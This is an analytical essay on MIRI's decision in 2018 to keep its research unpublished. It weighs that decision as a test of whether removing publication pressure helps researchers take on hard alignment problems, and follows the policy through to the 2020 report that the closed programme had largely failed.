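# MIRI's unpublished research, 2018 to 2020, as a test of freedom from publication pressure

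## MIRI before 2018 and the complaint about publication pressure

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its new results private, partly because its researchers expected to think better if they did not have to explain and defend early ideas. Two years later it said the main programme it had run privately had largely failed. The episode is an unplanned and imperfect test of the idea that the need to publish keeps researchers away from the hardest problems.

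Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. For some years it mainly wrote about AI risk for the public and tried to interest influential people in the subject. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research. Donations funded its work. In 2015 it took in $1.6 million and spent $1.65 million, according to Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation that reviewed MIRI in 2016 and later became its biggest funder.

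### What MIRI worked on

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. MIRI expected this to be very hard for systems smarter than people. It thought part of the difficulty was conceptual, because nobody could say precisely what it would mean for such a system to reason well, or to have a goal at all. In 2014 it published its main research agenda, called agent foundations, which used mathematics to address these conceptual problems. Standard theories of rational choice mostly assume that an agent is outside the world it reasons about and can treat that world as complete and separate, as a chess program can treat its board. An agent acting in the real world is part of that world, is smaller than it, and has to reason about itself as well.

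The tiling agents problem is a good example of MIRI's work before 2018. Suppose an AI system can build its own successor, and acts only when it can prove in some formal system T that the action is safe. The successor would follow the same rule. To approve it, the original system must know that whatever the successor proves safe is safe, so it must trust that statements provable in T are true. Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, prevents this. If T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" for some statement φ, then T already proves φ. A consistent T therefore cannot prove in general that the statements it proves are true. The system could give its successor a weaker formal system whose proofs it can trust, but that successor would need to give the next one a weaker system still, and so on. The open problem was to design an agent that can rationally approve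 a successor as strong a reasoner as itself, which can then do the same for its own successor, like identical tiles covering a floor.

Real AI systems do not decide what to do by searching for proofs, and MIRI did not expect them to. It wanted to understand how a reasoner could trust another reasoner like itself even in principle. It called this kind of aim "deconfusion", which Nate Soares (2018), then its executive director, defined roughly as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". In his example, a ten-year-old who asks what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation is confused, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. A modern student can avoid this confusion because later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts of infinity and passed them on.

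MIRI's best-known deconfusion result is logical induction, from 2016, which addresses how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that one has not had time to settle. For example, a sensible person who cannot compute the googolth decimal digit of pi would say the probability that it is a 7 is about one in ten. But the claim is already true or false, and ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the consequences of its beliefs, so under that theory the probability must be 1 or 0. Before 2016 there was no satisfactory theory of why one in ten is a sensible answer.

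The solution uses a hypothetical market in which a share in a statement φ pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price, between 0 and 1, can therefore serve as the probability of φ. A separate process produces more proofs each day. Traders are reasonably fast (polynomial-time) programs that bet against the market's prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, where "possible" covers every assignment of truth values that the proofs so far have not ruled out. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit the market.

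The main theorem is that a computable procedure for setting such prices exists. The condition on the prices implies that they converge and, in the limit, obey the ordinary laws of probability. They also reflect patterns among theorems well before the proofs arrive, since otherwise a trader who noticed the pattern would get rich. The procedure is far too slow to use. This didn't trouble Soares, who was excited that it was now possible to write down a theory of the subject, which nobody could do a few years earlier.

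By MIRI's own ratings, progress then slowed in some areas but not in others. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) rates each year's progress from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). The area that includes logical uncertainty received 5 for 2015, 5 for 2016 and 2 for 2017. The area that includes the tiling problem received 3, 4 and 4 for the same years.

### The complaint

Problems like these are hard to build a research career on because they are vague at the start, may take years, and can have good answers that look obvious once stated. MIRI's later history is a test of the hypothesis that researchers who must publish will drop such problems for ones that yield papers. If so, removing the need to publish should bring more progress on the hard problems.

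Thomas Kwa, who worked with MIRI for a year from September 2022, put the first half of this in concrete terms in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023). He had talked to dozens of people at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and thought the average author there would respond to the kind of opaque, intractable problem his team had faced by giving up and doing something else that would yield a paper. But he added that giving up and trying another angle is "not crazy", because sometimes the problem really is too hard for now.

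Yudkowsky was harsher, writing in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that almost everyone in AI safety works on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper saying so. If that gets them funded, he argued, they have no reason to start on something harder at which they will fail. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen wrote in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025) that the most important alignment problems tend to be what he calls illegible, meaning that their importance is hard to show to others, and therefore attract less funding, mentorship and collaboration. He also advised researchers to notice when they are secretly hoping an idea is good because of the recognition it would bring.

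The most detailed version of the complaint is John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on an easier problem and gets some toy results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. If this happens across a field, most of the people left in it work on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter, and this can happen without anyone being cynical.

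Bob needs something tangible to show, but it doesn't have to be a journal article. This matters for alignment because much of the field already skips journals. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a magazine article, cites reasons for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues that the AI professor David Krueger collected in 2023 from safety researchers outside universities. The researchers said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, or were too busy. A lot of alignment researchers would hardly feel publication pressure if it meant only pressure to get past peer reviewers.

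Wentworth also offers a second explanation that counts against the hypothesis. He describes a newcomer who glimpses the core difficulty, sees no way to start on it, turns to something easier within seconds, and finds a justification afterwards. This happens before any editor or funder is involved. If this is the main reason people avoid hard problems, letting them keep their work private will not solve it. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with far more technical training.

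One reviewer of Wentworth's essay objected more bluntly that much of what he condemns is correct prioritisation, since people choose problems they can make progress on, as they should. To tell whether researchers avoided a hard problem out of good judgement or cowardice, we would need to know which hard problems were soluble, and nobody in this argument knows that. Nobody in it offers data beyond conversations and personal impressions, either. Some testimony does support the basic claim that the prospect of a paper affects which problems researchers choose. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of outgoing papers affects which projects people will take on, since few want to spend a lot of time on something they may not get clearance to publish.

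"Publication pressure" in these arguments covers at least three different things, and a group could escape one of them without escaping the others:

- Exposition: the time and attention that go into writing results up for people who were not in the room.
- Problem choice: the pull towards questions that will produce something to show.
- Justification: the need to persuade outsiders, especially those with money, that the work is worth doing.

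### How much of it MIRI felt

Publication pressure seems to have had the least effect on MIRI's choice of problems. Nobody there needed papers for tenure, and the agenda looks nothing like one designed to please a conference committee. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo recalls the question that Soares said guided the research in 2015: what would we still be unable to solve, even if the challenge were far simpler? That question leads towards basic puzzles rather than quick results. MIRI kept working on the agenda's problems after Open Philanthropy's advisors said in 2016 that solving them would probably not be crucial to reducing AI risk. It had also announced a second agenda that May, closer to mainstream machine learning, but by 2018 it was listing progress on that agenda under "other" unless the work was closely connected to agent foundations.

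Exposition is a more mixed case. MIRI did write papers, though Soares disliked the form. In the 2018 post, he complained that no AI venue will take a paper whose message is that its authors used to be confused about something and are now slightly less so. He thought his own academic papers had done a poor job of explaining what he had been confused about. But MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) says that the benefits of the writing process and the resulting papers would often outweigh the drawbacks of writing up results. Soares also granted that the logical induction paper's authors became less confused while writing it. Time spent on exposition is therefore partly time spent on research, and a group that stops writing for outsiders gives up some of its own thinking.

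MIRI felt pressure to justify its research in order to get funding. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. To decide, it asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results and received five: three finished papers, one draft, and logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. Four technical advisors and eight outside academics helped with the review. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at the foundation, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

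Open Philanthropy's reviewers found MIRI's work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for a 2015 paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on software that reasons about its own proofs. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, partly because it was uncertain about its own assessment, partly to credit MIRI's early work in drawing attention to alignment, and partly to compensate MIRI for the time its senior staff had put into the review.

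MIRI had predicted this, telling the foundation beforehand that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more back-and-forth than they had time for, whether or not the research had made real progress. That may well have been true, but a group with weak results would also want funders to believe it. In the forum thread *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?*, a commenter who had a $1,000 bet running on Open Philanthropy's next review argued that it was hard to justify an organisation turning over $2 million a year on assurances that experts would come round if they gave MIRI the time.

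Open Philanthropy made its next grant to MIRI in 2017, sooner than it had planned, giving $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier rate. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* attributes the change largely to one very positive review of the logical induction work, by a machine-learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. The foundation's advisors were still sceptical of MIRI's research on balance. The foundation had also made more grants in AI safety by then and worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

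Logical induction had also been among the five results in 2016. At that stage MIRI had asked the foundation to keep it confidential, so no outside academic reviewed it. Only Dewey and the advisor Paul Christiano assessed it, from a presentation. MIRI needed very few papers by academic standards, but logical induction brought it far more money once there was a paper that an independent expert could read.

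The new grant also eased the pressure that had led to it. It was by far the largest contribution MIRI had received, according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), and Open Philanthropy intended it to cover about half of MIRI's budget from 2018 to 2020. Cryptocurrency donors also gave heavily in 2017, which was MIRI's best fundraising year up to then, according to its *2017 in review* (2018). But Open Philanthropy's support depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere, so MIRI still had to convince other donors when it stopped sharing most of its research with them.

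## MIRI's case for keeping research unpublished

MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy in November 2018, in a long post that several of its staff wrote and Nate Soares signed. From then on, most of what its researchers discovered would remain "internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI called this research "nondisclosed-by-default" and would usually release a result only if it expected a specific safety benefit from doing so.

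MIRI would now withhold a result unless it had a reason to publish, the reverse of what most research groups do. It could also share a result selectively, for example only with other safety groups that kept their work closed.

Soares summed up the case in five reasons:

1. MIRI was in a hurry to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future.
2. Outsiders would get little from MIRI's half-formed ideas.
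3. Researchers would reach the important insights sooner if they did not have to write for outsiders or justify their intuitions to them.
4. Insights about alignment might also help people build more capable AI, and researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about this.
5. Researchers could put off checking whether an idea was dangerous until someone wanted to release it, where previously they had done so before telling their own colleagues.

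He said he was describing how he saw the decision, not trying to give an argument that would lead any rational person to the same choice. But he then argued for most of his reasons at length.

### Haste and half-formed ideas

MIRI feared that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can, would cause a catastrophe if people built it with methods they could not interpret. Nobody there knew how long AGI would take to build, but the speed of progress in machine learning alarmed many of the staff. Urgency alone isn't a reason for secrecy, since a group short of time might publish everything immediately and hope that others help.

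Soares expected little help of this kind. He thought that people often have to clear up one confusion before they can clear up another, so the work has to go in sequence, and that small groups tend to do it. Machine-learning researchers had no use for logical induction. He also kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood why MIRI wanted the results.

Soares's main example was Michael Faraday, who discovered many electromagnetic phenomena using an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed the same understanding in a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations, and Soares thought MIRI's research at the time was at best like the notes. He expected MIRI's understanding to condense in the same way eventually, and preferred to wait until then before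 pressing it on anyone.

This example fits poorly with a policy of secrecy because, by Soares's own account, Maxwell got to his equations by reading Faraday. Most scientists didn't need Faraday's notes, but Maxwell did, and Faraday could hardly have identified him in advance. MIRI was betting that it could also do the equivalent of Maxwell's work itself, or that someone who could would join it in Berkeley. Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to work with the few outsiders who cared about the same problems. He called this a real drawback and invited them to get in touch or apply for a job.

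He also mentioned Archimedes, who did useful work in calculus thousands of years before anyone could teach it as a formal subject. This is good evidence that people can have correct intuitions before they can formalize them, though formalizing them may take a very long time.

*On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger 2018) linked to the announcement on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk, and some of the first replies came from readers there. Donald Hobson thought Soares had left out future researchers. Someone who might join MIRI in five years would be reading its existing work now, to learn the subject and find out whether they were good at it. He suggested that once MIRI understood an area well enough to be confident that its rough notes were safe, it post them without turning them into papers, since dedicated readers would get through them. This would have saved most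 of the time spent on exposition while still giving MIRI's researchers an audience.

### Working without an audience

Soares thought the audience was a distraction. He wrote that it is hard to convey how much mental effort researchers put into imagining how their work will look to others, and that they find out by spending a long time in a closed room, having promised themselves that nobody will share the conversation any time soon. He observed that people who did early-stage scientific work were often solitary or geographically isolated, and suggested that this may have made it easier for them to slowly develop a new way of dividing up a subject, without repeatedly translating it into the language everyone else was using.

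Another LessWrong commenter, John Maxwell, replied with a good example of what an audience asks for. He objected that MIRI used the word "optimization" in two senses. In machine learning it nearly always means finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function. MIRI also used it for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. Maxwell thought the two senses had little in common and that MIRI was confusing itself by using one word for both.

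Answering objections like this takes time, and a researcher with a promising new concept might do better to ignore them for a while. But Soares had written in the same post that he would struggle to explain what he meant by "optimization" without talking nonsense. An outsider had focused on a word that MIRI itself found confusing, and had a specific suggestion about what was wrong. MIRI could get much less of this kind of help with work it kept private.

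Soares named no scientists when he made the point about isolation, but Ben Pace, also replying on LessWrong, gave the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck as an example. Grothendieck worked alone from 1945 to 1948, following guidelines he had made up himself. He later wrote that this gave him a confidence in his mathematical ability that did not depend on consensus. He thought many of his contemporaries were more brilliant than he was but never got beyond the framework they had inherited. Pace said that this and similar examples made MIRI's decision look quite sensible to him.

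Grothendieck's testimony supports MIRI's view about as strongly as testimony can, but we remember him because he succeeded. People who worked alone for three years and found nothing rarely get asked about their methods. We would need to know how many of them there were to judge whether isolation helps.

Soares also compared MIRI to start-ups. Many founders say they could concentrate better in "stealth mode", when they kept their product secret, and when they had no money from venture capitalists. This comparison is closer to MIRI's situation because it covers funders as well as the public. But a start-up normally has to launch eventually and then finds out whether anyone wants its product, while MIRI had set no date for a launch.

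Focus was the benefit most closely tied to publication pressure, but Soares did not consider it a major reason on its own. He wrote only that there "may be some additional speed-up effects" from freeing researchers' attention. Researchers could also get this benefit in their public work, because MIRI had recently been telling them to worry less about appealing to a wide audience, follow the directions they found most compelling, and treat exposition as secondary.

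### The fear of helping capabilities

Soares gave much more space to information hazards, which are risks of harm from spreading true information. MIRI hoped to find a theory for building powerful AI systems that people could aim at chosen goals, but it could not tell in advance whether the theory would also make it easier to build ones that nobody could aim. Soares used two analogies to explain the difference.

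The harmless possibility is that MIRI's insights are like interval arithmetic. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so a calculated square root, for example, is usually slightly off. Interval arithmetic replaces the single number with a lower and an upper bound that are guaranteed to contain the true value. For the square root of 2, the bounds might be 1.414 and 1.415. Developing this method takes careful thought about rounding errors, but it doesn't make any calculation faster, so someone who discovered it could publish it without worrying that they had sped up AI. Soares wrote that if MIRI's insights were like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible once they were reasonably easy to explain.

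The danger is that an insight may turn out to be like probability theory, which was central to how people discovered modern machine learning. Researchers still use probability theory to think about their algorithms, though it can't sort pictures of cats on its own and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. A mathematician who published an early theorem in probability could not have foreseen this. Soares concluded that MIRI should be slow to release its insights, perhaps very slow, because it can take a long time to see where an insight leads.

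This argument is strongest if AGI is a long way off. If existing methods were close to producing it, other researchers would have little time to turn MIRI's theories into more capable systems. Soares accepted this, but people at MIRI disagreed about how soon AGI would come, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon. The argument from haste is strongest if AGI is near, so the two arguments cannot both apply at full strength, though a group that doesn't know how much time it has can reasonably care about both.

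Soares also thought the fear of helping capabilities was harming the research itself. He wrote that MIRI needed its researchers "to not have walls within their own heads". Researchers who expected to share their ideas about alignment had to think through the consequences of each one, in case it was dangerous. This took so much effort that many of them flinched away from having the ideas at all. Soares thought they were avoiding a large area that might include most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for. In his view, people who do research in public look only for ideas that are certainly fine to share, which rules out the many that are only probably fine.

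David Manheim replied on LessWrong that this "very much resonates" with him because biosecurity has a similar problem. People who work on preventing biological attacks avoid discussing some ideas publicly in case they prompt someone to attempt one. He agreed that separating what you think about from what you can discuss has a real downside.

MIRI's evidence came from what Soares called closed retreats and closed research rooms. Everyone knew that nobody would share the ideas, except perhaps after a long and irritating process and with everyone's active support. Researchers, including Soares, reported that they could think more freely and their brainstorming went further and wider.

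These reports are some evidence, since the researchers were describing their own experience and MIRI had tried the arrangement before adopting it widely. But Soares gave no numbers, and he did not name any result that researchers found by working in private and would probably have missed otherwise. People can also feel that they are thinking freely without thinking well. A brainstorming session without critics will usually produce a wider range of ideas, whether or not the extra ideas are any good.

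The fifth reason, about when to check for danger, is more modest and easier to accept. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quoted, said that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it, even though the work involved no practical engineering. If researchers have to make similar checks before discussing an idea with colleagues, they will spend a lot of time checking ideas that come to nothing. Under the new rule, they could talk first and check only the ideas that someone wanted to release. Soares said this helped even when the fears turned out to be silly.

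### Two changes at once

Comparing MIRI with a hypothetical group of medieval historians, whose discoveries could not hurt anyone, helps separate publication pressure from information hazards. The historians might also keep their work unpublished because they were in a hurry, believed their half-formed ideas were useless to others, or worked better without an audience. But they would have no reason to worry about advancing AI capabilities, and no safety check to postpone.

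Haste, half-formed ideas and focus are therefore the reasons that concern publication pressure. Of these, only focus implies that researchers will think better if they don't have to publish. Haste makes any gain in speed more valuable, and withholding half-formed ideas does less harm if outsiders can't use them.

The "walls" Soares described belong with information hazards, although his description sounds a lot like a complaint about publication pressure. His researchers dropped ideas because outsiders might find them too useful, whereas publication pressure makes researchers drop ideas that won't impress outsiders. Someone who had never worried about capabilities would not have had these walls, however many papers they had to write.

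MIRI could have dealt with publication pressure and information hazards separately. To relieve the pressure alone, it could have stopped writing papers and defending its intuitions, but left its notes public. To deal with the hazards alone, it could have kept its results secret but still required researchers to write them up properly and defend them to a few trusted outside experts. The 2018 policy removed both the general audience and the fear of spreading dangerous ideas. The closed retreats had already done the same, and Soares used the experience of closed rooms to support both the argument about walls and the argument about focus. So neither the retreats nor the policy could show how much researchers gained from each change.

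Later accounts from MIRI's side emphasize information hazards. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), Duncan Sabien, who worked at MIRI, said it had made its research private years earlier for fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligent AI. He distinguished this from the reason MIRI did not publish complete lists of its outputs and spending. There, he said, MIRI wanted to be able to try unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without the pressure to justify every one exhaustively.

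### How strictly MIRI applied the rule

The 2018 rule allowed exceptions, and in 2019 MIRI made one for Evan Hubinger's whole research agenda. Hubinger had been an intern at OpenAI and believed strongly in working with the rest of the field. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, Hubinger (2019) announced that he was joining MIRI and that his research would remain public by default. He and MIRI had discussed the policy and agreed that his agenda was a reasonable exception.

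Soares discussed the rule in a comment under Hubinger's post. (The comment is his, since MIRI's December fundraising post (MIRI, 2019) linked to Hubinger's page for his recent thoughts on how it practised nondisclosure.) He wrote that if everyone involved in a research programme thought it should obviously be public, it should be, without much bureaucracy. He expected the rule to help most when a researcher felt partly uneasy about publishing. It existed to spare researchers from deciding too early, and he did not want it to "make them jump through hoops". But he warned that the incentives in machine learning favour publishing so strongly that many people would call their work obviously safe when it wasn't.

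This arrangement was much looser than the one at the closed retreats. It probably still protected researchers from the fear of spreading something dangerous, because anyone uneasy could hold up a release. It offered less protection from publication pressure. If your colleagues can all agree next month that a result should be public, you may well keep wondering how it would look to outsiders.

### The expected costs and the forecast

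MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting would be harder, because sharing less research meant fewer chances to try working with people. It planned to make up for some of this with four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists, which it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that Salamon led. MIRI ran eight workshops in 2019 and said it typically drew its new hires and job trials from them.

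Researchers elsewhere would also stop receiving MIRI's insights as they arose. Soares was not very worried about this, since he thought those insights were of little use to most people so far. But a doctoral student who posted as TurnTrout was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited aims and effects, and said it would be frustrating to end up duplicating what MIRI already knew. He still understood the decision and thought it might be beneficial. Soares had also noted that the longer MIRI kept a result private, the more likely someone was to waste time rediscovering it.

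MIRI expected to face the other drawbacks more or less in full. Visitors and scholars elsewhere would give it less scientific feedback. Donors would find it harder to judge whether the work was worth supporting. Keeping secrets would also take time and cause some social friction.

According to Soares, these drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. MIRI could adopt it now because money was less of a constraint and it no longer thought outreach was what it did best.

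Soares predicted "a significant net speed-up to our research progress". That prediction could turn out to be wrong, so the policy was more than a matter of taste. If MIRI's researchers gained more from thinking freely than they lost through less feedback, fewer recruits and more overhead, they should have made more progress than they would have by working in public.

However, Soares did not say how large a speed-up would be significant, how to measure it, or by when it should appear. MIRI's yearly ratings of its own progress could have served as a baseline, but he did not connect his prediction to them. MIRI had also just started a new kind of research, so comparing its progress before and after 2018 would not isolate the effect of not publishing. Two of the drawbacks MIRI accepted, weaker feedback and less visible work, would also make it harder for MIRI and its donors to notice if the prediction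 was failing.

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a regular summary of work in the field, thought the policy seemed reasonable if one accepted MIRI's view, though he had not thought about it much. The announcement contained too few technical details for him to say anything useful about the new research. He supported deconfusion in general but suspected that it was harder than MIRI believed, or that people could succeed with the concepts they already had. Pace thought secrecy was a very bad strategy for outreach and for building a field, but made sense for a group that cared only about its own research progress.

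The news site Axios reported MIRI's decision in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, and called it the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about publishing dangerous AI research. At the time, AI researchers routinely put their papers online for free before peer review.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, was more sympathetic. In *Google obtains new ImageNet state-of-the-art with GPipe*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, Clark (2018) wrote that secrecy was "not so crazy" and that many AI researchers were privately considering when to keep work to themselves. OpenAI had said in its charter that April that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its own publishing. Clark told Axios that MIRI's step seemed useful, if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences. Because MIRI's research was closed, much of that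 data would have to come from MIRI's own reports on its progress.

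## What the closed programme set out to do and what it reported

The new research that MIRI kept private began in 2017 and relied much more on engineering than agent foundations did. Most of what outsiders know about this closed programme comes from MIRI's roughly annual updates.

Benya Fallenstein had started a predecessor to some of this work around 2015, and Yudkowsky and Soares later contributed ideas. In early 2017 MIRI called the new directions "very preliminary and exploratory". It planned to keep them private at least until late that year, then consider making projects public. Instead, the 2018 policy extended the same privacy to most of its research.

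### The three aims

Nate Soares described three themes in November 2018. The most ambitious was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", as an alternative to gradient descent, the method behind most modern AI. In gradient descent, a program measures how wrong a neural network's answers are, works out how to adjust each of the network's internal numbers to make the answers slightly less wrong, and repeats this a huge number of times. The resulting network can work very well, but nobody chose the numbers and it is hard to say what they do.

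MIRI thought a powerful system built with gradient descent would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made networks much more robust. It wanted a method that people could understand and direct from the start. The method did not have to be faster or cheaper than gradient descent, but it had to be broadly applicable for some of the same reasons gradient descent is. This is very demanding, because a general replacement for gradient descent would be a major discovery even apart from its value for safety. Soares acknowledged that many ways of attempting it were "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed" but believed MIRI's had a chance.

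The second aim was to work out parts of cognition that could be "very transparent as cognition". A traditional chess program is a simple example, because a programmer can list the moves it considered and see why it rejected each one. A programmer who looks inside a neural network sees only numbers. MIRI did not want to return to traditional AI, in which people write the symbols and rules by hand. It wanted to keep some connection with systems whose thinking comes from many small operations that mean little individually. Soares did not explain how MIRI hoped to combine transparency with this kind of system.

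MIRI also planned to experiment with deeper alignment problems than anyone had put into a computer before. Soares didn't say which ones, but in the part of the post meant to attract recruits, he asked whether there is a loophole-free way to limit how much optimization happens inside an optimizer. An AI system with a limit on how hard it searches for a plan could stay within that limit by writing a second program that searches harder, so a loophole-free limit would have to cover the second program too.

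MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language whose programs look much like mathematical definitions. Before a Haskell program runs, the compiler checks that each piece of data has the right type, and it rejects code that, for example, adds a number to a name. Type theory, the mathematics behind these checks, allows much more informative types. In some languages, a programmer can give a sorting function a type guaranteeing that its output is in order. If the function passes the check, the programmer has in effect proved that it sorts correctly. MIRI looked for people who had worked with such type systems.

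Soares promised recruits clear feedback, such as "did my code type-check?" or "do we have a proof?" This feedback is quick and hard to argue with, but a compiler can only confirm that a program has a certain property. A person still has to judge whether that property matters for alignment. MIRI based this judgement mostly on abstract arguments, which Soares admitted were only weakly supported by concrete demonstrations. He wrote that many people at MIRI had long-term models of which short-term feats would indicate progress. MIRI did not publish those models with the update, so outsiders could not check whether the feats happened.

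Soares said MIRI would not share the technical details any time soon. In its main updates of 2018, 2019 and 2020, MIRI did not describe any of the new algorithms or experiments, or name the alignment problems it was testing in code. It also did not list who worked on the programme or say how much of the budget the programme took.

### Staff and money

In December 2017 MIRI (2017) set a goal of hiring around ten research staff in two years, mostly software engineers. It said it was generally happy to pay excellent applicants whatever they needed to join. Its first engineers included Jesse Liptrap, who had a doctorate in mathematics and had worked at Google, and Nick Tarleton, formerly the lead architect at a search start-up.

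Soares believed the new research could use many more people than agent foundations could. MIRI had previously known how to speed up its work only with a rather unusual kind of mathematician, but it now thought that excellent engineers from many backgrounds could contribute, even without a doctorate or any experience of machine learning.

By late November 2018, MIRI had added only two research staff, though it still thought ten was achievable (MIRI, 2018). A year later it had added eight, and a ninth was due to start in February 2020 (MIRI, 2019). That hire would bring the research team, which had doubled in two years, to 20 people, including one on a six-month trial.

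Not all of the new people worked on the closed programme. Evan Hubinger had his public agenda, for example, and the Haskell programmer Edward Kmett had his own project to make programming languages both highly reliable and efficient. Kmett also helped MIRI with recruiting and contributed ideas to its engineering work. MIRI paid him $428,513 in 2019, nearly three times what it paid Yudkowsky, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

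MIRI's total spending more than doubled between 2018 and 2020. The table compares the figures in its tax filings with the central estimates it had published the year before.

| Year | MIRI's estimate the year before | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2.8 million | $3.66 million |
| 2019 | $4.8 million | $6.05 million |
| 2020 | $6.8 million | $7.72 million |

MIRI spent more than it expected in all three years. In 2018 this was because donors had been unusually generous and it found more ways to use the money, such as wider recruiting. In 2020 it was largely because MIRI paid to relocate staff and take precautions during the pandemic. The programme does not seem to have been short of money, at least compared with MIRI's own plans.

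MIRI spent $17.4 million from 2018 to 2020, or $19.5 million including 2017, when the programme began. These figures are upper bounds on the programme's cost, because they also cover MIRI's other research and its administration.

MIRI's 2018 tax return, reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, lists $2.56 million in research costs, about 70% of total spending that year. If the share was similar in 2019 and 2020, MIRI spent about $12 million on all research over the three years. The closed programme was its largest focus, so it probably cost several million dollars, but nobody outside MIRI can be much more precise than that.

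### From excitement to "largely failed"

MIRI was cautious at first. In its 2017 fundraising post, it warned donors that experimenting means "most things tried don't work" and said it did not want to set expectations of immediate success.

A year later Soares was much more confident. He still called the work "blue sky" research, but he wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Some of his colleagues hoped it might eventually lead to ways to attack every basic problem in aligning AI systems that perform limited tasks. Soares was excited mainly because lines of research kept leading to promising new ones, and strands that had looked unrelated turned out to be connected.

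Good research programmes often have both features. But a programme that isn't answering its original questions can also keep raising new ones, and connections between ideas are only valuable if the ideas are good. Soares gave readers no way to tell which kind of programme this was.

MIRI was also optimistic in its 2018 tax return, where it described that year's progress on all its research directions as steady, significant and in line with its high expectations. Malo Bourgon, then MIRI's chief operating officer, signed the return in November 2019. The following month, Soares told donors that progress in 2019 had been "slower than expected".

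These statements are about different years, so both could be true. If so, the programme fell behind its leaders' expectations in the same year that MIRI's spending rose by about two thirds and most of its new researchers arrived. That is disappointing for research that was supposed to speed up as more people joined, though new staff usually need time to become productive.

Soares still had "a sense of steady progress" in December 2019. He said he felt less confused each week than the week before. He and his colleagues would get stuck, stare at the difficulty for hours, realise they had been thinking about something wrongly, and come away understanding it better. For example, they might notice that order theory was the right tool for three problems that had seemed different. (Order theory is the mathematics of arrangements in which some things come before others, like the tasks in a building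 project.) Pieces of different frameworks would then turn out to be the same, and the frameworks would get simpler.

Progress on deconfusion should make researchers feel less confused, but people can also feel less confused without understanding a subject any better. The usual test is to try using the new understanding. Soares hoped that this kind of progress would eventually lead to exciting results on the main obstacles to alignment. He was disappointed by how much time had instead gone into clearing up his own confusion and strengthening his frameworks, and said he had expected more exciting results sooner.

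He now expected them "reasonably soon". He did not say how soon, and added that years can pass between sizeable results in research like this. MIRI remained optimistic that more researchers would bring faster progress, and planned to hire about ten more by the end of 2021.

In December 2020 Bourgon reported limited progress on the directions that MIRI's leaders had been most excited about. MIRI (2020) quoted Soares as writing that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep focusing their main efforts on it. MIRI put this more mildly in its newsletter, writing that it had made less concrete progress than expected and was scaling the work back.

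Soares reported a loss of hope in the project, not an experiment that refuted its central idea or a proof that it could not work. He was unsure why the project had failed, and he and many others at MIRI still had some hope in the underlying theory. The failure is therefore about as hard for outsiders to examine as the earlier progress. Outsiders know that two people with full access to the work gave up on it as their main project, but not what those two saw in the work that led them to do so.

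Some of the staff who had worked on the programme were leaving MIRI, some were trying to rescue the research, and others were moving on to new experiments. MIRI no longer expected much growth, and it expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021. It decided not to hold a formal fundraiser that winter because it wanted to wait until its plans were more solid.

MIRI came close to its hiring target, but its predictions about the research were much less accurate. About two years after Soares wrote that nobody expected the research to die soon, he and Yudkowsky had stopped prioritising it. In 2019, Soares expected exciting results reasonably soon, but a year later they had not arrived, or at least not in a form that persuaded him to continue.

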